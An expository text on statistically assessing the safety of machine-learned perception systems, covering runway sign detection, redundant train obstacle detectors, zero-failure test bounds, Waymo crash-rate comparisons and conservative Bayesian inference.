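1. The pilots are supposed to see the signs for themselves, so the warning is an extra layer of protection. Its failure is classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
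2. A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes. The component's share for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of what a minor failure could reach over an average flight of four hours.
3. An average flight passes two such signs, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each. Pai calls this the limit per taxi operation.

At the limit, a pilot would go about 2,500 flights between missed warnings. An ordinary road-scene detector, such as the one Herd and colleagues tested, misses far more than one object in 5,000. The braking system can tolerate a fairly poor network because the camera photographs each sign several times. It delivers 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in any 6 of them. The system therefore misses a sign only when the network fails on 7 or more images.

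Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of missing the sign altogether:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images fail. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.68 × 10⁻⁵. The term for 8 misses is 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴, or 0.32 × 10⁻⁵, and the other four terms together add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or about one sign in 20,000.

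| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25% of it |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% of it |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | all of it |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | about 20 times as high |

Pai sets the required miss rate per image at 10% and treats 12.4% as the most that the system could tolerate. The chance of missing a sign grows roughly with the seventh power of this rate. A network at 10% therefore has only a quarter of the tolerable chance of missing a sign, but a rise of a quarter in its miss rate per image would quadruple that chance and use up the margin. Testers would have to measure the rate quite precisely to be sure of the margin, and Pai calculates that this takes at least 26,393 independent images.

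The choice of formula also matters. Pai took the braking system from a 2024 design study by Dmitriev and colleagues, who used the Poisson distribution, allowed a miss rate of 19% per image and required only five detections. By the binomial formula, a system with that miss rate and detection requirement would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice Pai's target.

Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms. He assumes that nothing else near the runway looks like a No Entry sign, and admits that his requirements are too optimistic until he has accounted for such errors. Requiring fewer detections before a warning would catch more signs, but it would also make it easier for a few mistaken detections to trigger a false alarm.

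### When the images fail together

The binomial formula treats the 12 images as independent chances to see the sign, but misses in successive images tend to cluster. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

In an extreme case, a network that misses a sign in one image misses it in all 12. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

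A much weaker dependence is enough to break the limit. Suppose the misses are independent on nearly every approach, but occasionally a sign is so dirty or badly lit that the network misses it in every image. The independent misses already use 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the allowance, leaving 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. One such sign in about 6,700 approaches uses up the rest. That would raise the per-image miss rate only from 10% to about 10.01%, so a tester who looked at images one by one would almost certainly not notice it.

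Weather has a similar effect even if there are no signs that the network always misses. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5% of images on nine approaches out of ten, and in 55% on the tenth because of glare. The average is still 10%, but on approaches with glare the system misses the sign 53% of the time, even if the network's errors on individual images are independent. Overall, the system misses 5.3% of signs, over 260 times the target.

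An engineer can also calculate a limit that holds for any pattern of misses. With a miss rate of p, the network misses 12p images per approach on average, and the system loses a sign only if the network misses at least 7 of the 12. The share of lost signs therefore cannot exceed 12p / 7. To keep this below 2 × 10⁻⁴, p must be at most 0.012%, which is about 860 times stricter than Pai's 10%. The right requirement lies between 0.012% and 12.4%, and narrowing that range requires evidence about how the misses cluster.

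### Pai's defence

Pai's main defence is that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished component on correlated images. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so limits derived from random errors meet the target "by construction".

The argument from construction fails for the limit on single images. A network could detect nine out of ten signs in every image of them and miss the tenth sign in all of its images. It would meet the 10% limit exactly but miss 500 times as many signs as is acceptable. Random errors are far from the worst pattern that a 10% miss rate allows, although they do lie between perfection and total failure.

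Another of Pai's requirements partly addresses the clustering of misses by limiting them to 18.7% of the images in a sequence, or 2 out of 12. But a network with independent misses at the permitted 10% rate would exceed this limit on 11% of approaches, and the network that misses every tenth sign completely would exceed it on 10%. The share of sequences over the limit therefore hardly distinguishes an acceptable network from a dangerous one.

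The separation between setting a requirement and checking it is easier to defend. Pai's first requirement is the target itself, fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, and a test on whole approaches would expose a network that misses every tenth sign. Developers can then use the 10% limit on the miss rate per image to reject a network without arranging thousands of approaches to runway signs. They would still need the larger test, because the miss rate per image alone is very little evidence about the warning system.

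### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

The same assumption has a larger role in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), which calculates how often a freight train with no staff on board would fail to report an obstacle on the track. The trains travel at up to 120 km/h, and the paper takes 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate, on the grounds that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

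The train relies on duplicate equipment to make up for a missed detection, whereas Pai's system relies on repeated images. Each detection module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects it, so it misses an obstacle only when both channels do. Three such modules run in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear.

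The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. The team chose this figure as an example, because published results suggested that neither kind of channel could get below 2%. If all misses are independent, the rest is multiplication:

1. Both channels of a module miss the obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
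3. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The hazard rate is therefore 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is nearly 300 times better than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The study gives the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and both are far above the limit. By the same arithmetic, two modules would reach 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, still about double the limit.

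Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind could already meet the limit with cameras alone. This conclusion depends on the six channels missing obstacles independently, but all six cameras face the same stretch of track. If one obstacle in about 840,000 were invisible to all of them, the hazard rate would reach 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 1% of each channel's misses were shared by all six, the rate would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 300 times the limit.

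The team did consider common causes of failure. Fog, snow and sandstorms can blind every camera at once, but the team expects at least one channel to detect that its images are useless, and the train would then make an emergency stop. For the remaining cases, they propose testing whether the channels are independent. Software identifies the pixels that determined each channel's output, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically associated. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

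Passing this test would not establish that the channels fail independently, which multiplying their miss rates requires. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same object, such as a dark tree trunk lying across dark ballast. Testers could check independence more directly by counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle, but if the true rate is 0.0016, they would need thousands of obstacles to see even a few double misses. Confirming the rate at which all six channels miss the same obstacle would take billions of obstacles.

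The team also has a method for finding types of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. It is based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every coupon in a set. Testers group obstacle images that the network handles alike, then draw images from a large collection until every group has turned up. They then suppose that one more group exists at a chosen frequency, and calculate how many more draws would very probably reveal it. If those draws reveal nothing new, they conclude with a stated confidence that the network has no such gap. The team proposes this method because measuring small error rates by counting errors takes enormous samples. But a type that makes up one obstacle in 10,000 still takes 10,000 random images on average to appear, and it never will if the collection doesn't contain it.

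The existing railway standard, EN 50129, poses another difficulty because it lets engineers count redundancy only against random hardware faults, and a trained network's errors are not random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore look to UL 4600 for certification. They assume independence as part of the evidence that the train is safe, so they need much stronger support for it than Pai, who uses it only to set a development goal. They mention that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could lower the hazard rate further. These sensors could also make the independence assumption more believable, since a tree trunk that cameras cannot detect in the dark may still reflect a laser pulse.

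## Estimating a failure rate from tests and road miles

A developer who has derived a limit, such as Pai's 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, has to show that the finished component meets it. The simplest evidence is a long test without a failure. A short calculation then gives the largest failure probability that is still plausible, since such a test can't show that the probability is zero.

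### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a component fails on each demand independently with probability p. It survives n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 0.001, it survives 1,000 demands 37% of the time, so 1,000 demands without a failure are weak evidence that p is below 0.001.

Testers therefore choose a confidence level c, commonly 95%, and make the test long enough that a component with failure probability p would pass with probability of only 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c and solving for n gives

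n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence the formula simplifies to n = 3/p. To show that the miss rate is below Pai's limit of 0.0002, the system must make 3 / 0.0002, or about 15,000, approaches to a sign without a miss.

| Limit to be shown | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 693 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
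| 10⁻⁶ per demand | 693,000 demands | 3.0 million demands | 4.6 million demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 693 million hours | 3.0 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

A test that allows failures has to be longer. To show the same limit p at 95% confidence, testers need about 4.7/p demands if they allow one failure and 6.3/p if they allow two. They have to choose how many to allow before the test starts. If a team plans for 3,000 demands without a failure, has one failure and then extends the test to 4,740 demands, it gives the component two chances to pass. A component with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would then pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

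The test can also reject components that meet the limit. A component that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p demands without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1/58 of the limit.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability were at or above the limit, a test of this length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the component has a 95% chance of being below the limit. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) call these two meanings of confidence radically different, although people base decisions on either one.

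An invented example shows the difference. A laboratory tests 100 detectors on 3,000 demands each. Ninety of them fail once in 1,000 demands, slightly more often than is acceptable, and ten fail once in 100,000. On average, about 4.5 of the bad detectors pass by luck, along with 9.7 of the good ones. Nearly a third of the detectors that pass are bad, although the laboratory tests every one at 95% confidence. If all 100 were bad, about five would still pass.

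To estimate the probability that a particular component meets its limit, an assessor also needs to judge before the test how reliable it is likely to be. Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed.

### The RAND study

The best-known application of the zero-failure bound is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles these cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In the United States, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 95% confidence, the bound gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

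That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate takes many more miles. A count of x deaths has a standard error of about √x, so estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

Showing a modest improvement is just as slow. Suppose the cars are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, they would have about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. That gap is just large enough to be statistically significant, but the cars' count could easily be a few deaths higher by chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a 5-billion-mile trial would detect the improvement only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 more than five centuries.

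| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than humans', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below humans', with 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on a fixed, known human rate. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before selling them. The difficulty is greatest when a car is only slightly safer than a human driver. Demonstrating that a car was 80% safer would take far fewer miles.

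### The case against testing for extreme reliability

Aircraft need far more test hours by the same calculation, because a catastrophic failure condition is allowed only once in a billion flight hours. A hundred aircraft flying continuously for a year log 876,000 hours. If nothing fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 3,400 times the limit. Even 10,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for 34 years without a failure to bring the bound down to the limit.

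Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made this a general argument about software in separate 1993 papers. Zhao and colleagues summarise the problem: some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could give enough confidence in it. Such requirements came to be called "ultra-high reliability". Any failure during the test reduces that confidence further.

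Redundancy reduces the testing needed for each channel, but not for the system as a whole. If two channels each fail once in 32,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in a billion. Testers could check each channel with about 95,000 demands without a failure. But as with the six-camera obstacle detector, they would still have to confirm that the channels rarely fail together, which would take three billion demands for this pair.

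The argument covers only testing. It does not show that an aircraft's software is unsafe, and engineers have long supported their strictest claims with other evidence, such as design reviews and proofs about the code. Zhao and colleagues point out that machine learning rules out most of these established methods, so safety claims must rely more on testing. They see more promise in a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the car, because engineers might build it without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods.

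### Hoeffding's inequality and Pai's 26,393 images

Pai's limit on single images is far looser than any of these. His network is allowed to miss a sign in 10% of images, and the system can tolerate up to 12.4% if the misses are independent. Failures are common at such rates, and the tester must measure the rate precisely.

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed error rate is likely to stray from the true one. For n independent samples,

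P(observed and true rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

He sets ε to half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, or 0.012, and allows a 0.001 probability of a larger error. Solving for n gives ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images. Because ε is squared, halving the tolerated error would quadruple the number of images required.

The inequality holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where results scatter most. Pai therefore calls the figure a pessimistic worst case. A binomial calculation can take into account that the rates in question are near 10%, so it requires many fewer images. Suppose a tester takes 7,250 independent images and accepts the network if it misses the sign in no more than 812 of them, or 11.2%. A network with a true miss rate of 12.4% would pass less than once in 1,000 tests, and one with a rate of 10% would fail less than once in 1,000. This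 test gives comparable protection with little more than a quarter of the images the inequality requires.

Hoeffding's inequality is a very poor tool for rare failures. Its one-sided version needs 1.5 million failure-free demands to show a failure probability below 0.001 at 95% confidence, while the zero-failure bound needs 3,000.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that the test inputs represent the operational profile, that the trials are independent, and that someone judges every outcome correctly. Each of these assumptions is harder to justify for learned systems.

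Developers update a learned system often, and retraining can change every parameter in a network, so in principle each version needs its own test. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks logs 24 million miles per version. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the version's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, over 11 times the human rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate across versions may still be a fair first approximation if an unchanging safety subsystem prevents most of the accidents that the learned parts would otherwise cause. The accuracy of that approximation depends on how well the subsystem handles the new version's errors, which may differ from the old version's.

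Reusing test data can also make a pass weaker evidence. If developers run 20 versions on the same 3,000 images and keep one that passes, the 5% error rate no longer applies. Suppose all 20 versions have a failure rate at the limit and their results are independent. The chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

When a system moves to a new place, its earlier test inputs may no longer be representative. Human drivers have about 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where Waymo's driverless taxis operate, and 6.71 on those in San Francisco. A good safety record in Phoenix would therefore have been weak evidence that a car was safe in San Francisco.

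Consecutive video frames are correlated, so filming a few hundred approaches would not provide Pai's 26,393 independent samples. If the misses within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, its 12 images contain as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The tester would then need about 171,600 images from 14,300 approaches. Even these approaches may be correlated if they come from a few airports in good weather.

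The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the people who label the test images miss half of the pedestrians that the network misses, because both have trouble with dark clothing at night. Then 3,000 demands without a known failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If a second network does the labelling, it may miss almost everything the first one misses. Evidence from the road is attractive partly because crashes are easier to judge than labels.

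### Waymo's driving record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. The project became Waymo, now a taxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same counties. It counts its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require for any physical contact that causes alleged damage or injury. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding motorways. Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo weights the benchmark for each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

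| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

These rates count every crash that a Waymo car was in, whoever was at fault. They are also rates per vehicle, and a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

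The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson and binomial distributions. By the Poisson formula, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes. For all injury crashes, it is about 79% to 85%.

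Those intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count, not errors in the benchmark. One possible source of error is the benchmark's correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that, by a national estimate, are never reported to police. Waymo acknowledges that this share may differ between cities and that its uncertainty is hard to calculate. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the estimated reduction would shrink to 74%, which is still large.

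The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, led by Kusano. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark. At 56.7 million miles, the researchers could analyse eleven types of crash separately, and collisions between vehicles at junctions showed the largest reduction. The latest figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against 404 predicted from the benchmark, but 88 rear-end crashes, only 48% fewer than predicted.

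The benefit to car occupants does not appear to come with greater risk to other road users. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted by the benchmark, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, they kept 22% of 736 crashes from all companies. Of the crashes kept, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving.

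TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers used judgement in choosing which crashes to include, but they would have had to count more than three times as many Waymo crashes for the two rates to be equal.

The results for individual cities are less stable. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample. Waymo's own page gives 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and different periods, but the percentage depends heavily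 on what the researchers count.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The federal reporting rules have also changed, with an amended order taking effect in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

### Objections to the comparison

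Some critics object to the benchmark because it includes distracted drivers and older cars with fewer safety features than Waymo's. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics suggest the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

Waymo's low claim rate does not seem to be mainly due to its cars being newer. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the newer cars had modern driver-assistance features. Emergency braking alone roughly halves rear-end crashes, according to Waymo, and these are only about a quarter of all crashes.

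The answer about careful drivers is less complete. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody records how many miles they drive. The RAND study allows a rough check. Alcohol, distraction and fatigue were factors in 41%, 10% and 2.5% of fatal crashes. If the same shares applied to serious crashes, and all of those crashes were removed, the benchmark would fall from 58 to about 27, still far above Waymo's three. But Britain's "careful and competent" driver may also be better than average in ways these categories miss.

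Another criticism is that averages hide particular faults. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety pages can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo replies that it has to report every crash, and that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. This answers the concern about minor crashes, but not about incidents without a crash, such as blocking a fire engine. A dangerous fault that occurs once in ten million miles could also go unnoticed in the average. Waymo has recalled its software over specific faults despite its good overall record.

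Waymo shows that once the human sample exceeds about 100 million miles, adding more hardly changes the confidence interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's own small number of crashes. Infobae's further objection, that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is marginal beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, is therefore mistaken about statistical precision. It is stronger as a point about coverage, since the results don't include snow, rural roads or, so far, motorways.

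The results also do not give a failure probability for any learned component. They reflect the performance of the whole service, including its maps, its several kinds of sensor and the staff who advise the cars remotely, as well as the actions of other drivers who swerve in time. A pedestrian detector could get worse without visibly changing the crash rate if the rest of the system made up for it.

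### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, which it includes in broader categories rather than reporting separately. For now, it cites simulated reconstructions of past fatal crashes.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million required by Kalra and Paddock's zero-failure bound. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 5.2% chance of the same record, just above the usual 5% threshold. With one death, the 95% upper limit would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national rate is only a rough guide here, because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

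If the true reduction is large, the question may be answered soon. Suppose Waymo's death rate is 80% below the national one. It would then have an 87% chance of recording at most two deaths in about 580 million miles, few enough to show at 95% confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach the total around the start of 2028. Those miles would span many versions of the software and probably several new cities, so the result would be an average over a changing fleet. It would also come years after the cars went into service, whereas Kalra and Paddock had asked what developers could prove beforehand.

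## Combining test results with prior evidence

Before a car first drives without a human, its developers have reviewed its design, run it in simulators and perhaps operated similar cars. The zero-failure bound does not use this evidence, but Bayesian inference can. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to get the *posterior*.

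### Updating a belief about a failure rate

The assessor multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the chance that a system with that rate would produce the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose a car has either the death rate of human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, or a hundredth of it, and both are equally likely before testing. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. A car at the human rate has a 0.336 probability of doing this, and the safer car has a 0.989 probability. The probability that the car is the safer one rises from 50% to 0.989 / (0.989 + 0.336), or about 75%.

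The true rate could be anything from zero to one death per mile, so a complete prior has to cover infinitely many possibilities. Assessors often choose a standard formula. Two conventional choices for people who claim to know little are the *uniform* prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, and the *Jeffreys* prior, which gives more weight to the extremes. With the uniform prior, a car needs 275 million miles without a death to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. This is the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. The Jeffreys prior reduces the requirement to about 176 million miles.

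The choice of prior matters so much because a record without deaths contains little information. If the cars had caused 43 deaths, the mileages required under the two priors would agree to within about 1%. Neither prior describes what an engineer believes. The uniform prior implies that, before any testing, the car has about one chance in 92 million of being as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can make the conclusion dangerously wrong when there are few or no failures.

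### Looking for the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less from the assessor:

1. The assessor states a partial belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than this goal".
2. The method considers every prior that agrees with the statement.
3. It reports the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any of these priors would give after the test.

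A theorem identifies the least favourable prior, so nobody has to try the priors one by one. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, ε is the engineering goal, θ is the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p is the limit the assessor wants to claim, which is less strict than the goal. For a test without failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p.

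Both points follow from trying to make the clean record as unconvincing as possible. Among cars that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to finish the test without a failure. Among cars that are too dangerous, one that only just misses the limit is the most likely to finish it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is therefore at least

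θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst-case prior depends on the question, so an assessor who wants the expected death rate needs a different prior from one who wants the confidence that the rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst-case prior for another question can produce optimistic answers, even though the assessor meant to be cautious.

### Deriving 69 and 476 million miles

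To find the mileage needed for confidence c, set the expression equal to c and solve for n. For small rates, this gives

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

The death rate for human driving is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose the developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p − ε = 1.079 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence, c/(1 − c) is 19.

- With 90% prior confidence, (1 − θ)/θ is 1/9. The logarithm of 19/9 is 0.747, and dividing by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles.
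- With 10% prior confidence, (1 − θ)/θ is 9. The logarithm of 171 is 5.14, which gives 476 million miles.

The same formula gives the mileage for other starting points.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with about 50% confidence needs roughly the same 275 million miles as the zero-failure bound, although 95% confidence means something different in each case.

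The last row shows how heavily the conclusion depends on the prior. In the 90% case, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its goal, and 69 million clean miles raise them only to 19 to 1. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of the same record.

### Claims stricter than the goal

CBI never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and the company wants to claim that it is 200 times safer. The assessor's belief is compatible with a prior in which every possible death rate is above the limit for the new claim. This worst-case prior gives the claim a probability of zero, and no number of miles without a death can raise that probability, because updating only multiplies it.

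Claims just short of the goal are possible, but the mileage they require grows without limit as the difference p − ε shrinks towards zero. To show with 90% prior confidence that the rate is within 10% of the goal, the cars would need about 69 billion failure-free miles, compared with 25 billion for the zero-failure bound. An assessor can avoid the restriction only with further evidence that justifies some confidence in a rate below ε.

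### The cost of one death

A single death changes the least favourable prior. It now assumes that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, because such a car would hardly ever kill anyone and the death would be strong evidence that the car being tested does not meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a burst tyre could kill someone even if the software were perfect. A car at the human rate is about 11 million times more likely to cause a death in a given mile than a car at the floor.

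Suppose the company has driven its 69 million miles and then has a death. To restore 95% confidence in the human-level claim, the total mileage n must satisfy

9 × (10⁻¹⁵ / 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) × e^(pn) = 19

This gives n = 1.56 billion miles, or about 1.49 billion more without another death. At the pace of Waymo's fleet in early 2026, that would take over seven years. A company with a longer record before its first death would have been claiming a stricter limit, and restoring that claim can take more miles. If the death came after 690 million miles, the company would need to drive nearly 12 billion more. For extremely long records, the additional distance approaches 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles.

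Zhao and colleagues also compare the methods for two other claims. The table adds the zero-death case, and each row has its own limit.

| Deaths seen | Limit claimed, deaths per 100 million miles | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | CBI with 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million miles | 176 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 948 million | 3.88 billion |
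| 43 | 0.872 | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 78.9 billion |

CBI requires fewer miles than the alternatives as long as no deaths occur, but many more after a death. Part of that increase comes from the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. If an assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹², one death after 69 million miles would require about 850 million more miles instead of 1.49 billion.

### Evidence from another city or version

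Cars move to new cities and receive new software, so an assessor needs to know how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues add a second belief to the calculation, the confidence φ that the death rate in the new city, or with the new software, is no higher than before. If φ is 100%, every old mile counts in full. If φ is lower, the worst case includes a car that was almost perfect in the first city but is worse than a human driver in the second.

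With θ = 90% and φ = 99%, the least favourable prior has three possibilities. The table shows how each one's weight changes after 69 million clean miles in the first city and 19 million in the second. The weights are not rescaled.

| Possibility | At the start | After the first city | After the second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal in both cities | 89 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| Just worse than human drivers in both | 10 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
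| Nearly perfect in the first, just worse than human drivers in the second | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Confidence in the claim for the second city | 89% | 93.9% | 95% |

The first 69 million miles do not make the third possibility less likely, because a nearly perfect car would also have a clean record over that distance. Only driving in the second city makes it less likely.

At φ = 80%, this possibility starts with a weight of 20. Zhao and colleagues put the additional mileage at around 170 million (their formula gives 177 million). That is more than the 69 million needed in the first city, even though the company now has more evidence. They explain that the assessor had 90% confidence in the goal for the first city but has no such direct belief about the second, only 80% confidence that it is no worse. An assessor who could separately justify the 90% belief for the second city should add it to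 the calculation.

A longer record in the first city helps only up to a point. At φ = 99%, about 93 million clean miles there would make further testing in the second city unnecessary. Beyond about 14 billion miles, testing in the second city becomes necessary again, because such a long record is stronger evidence that the car is nearly perfect in the first city than that it merely meets its goal there. At φ = 80%, no mileage in the first city is enough by itself.

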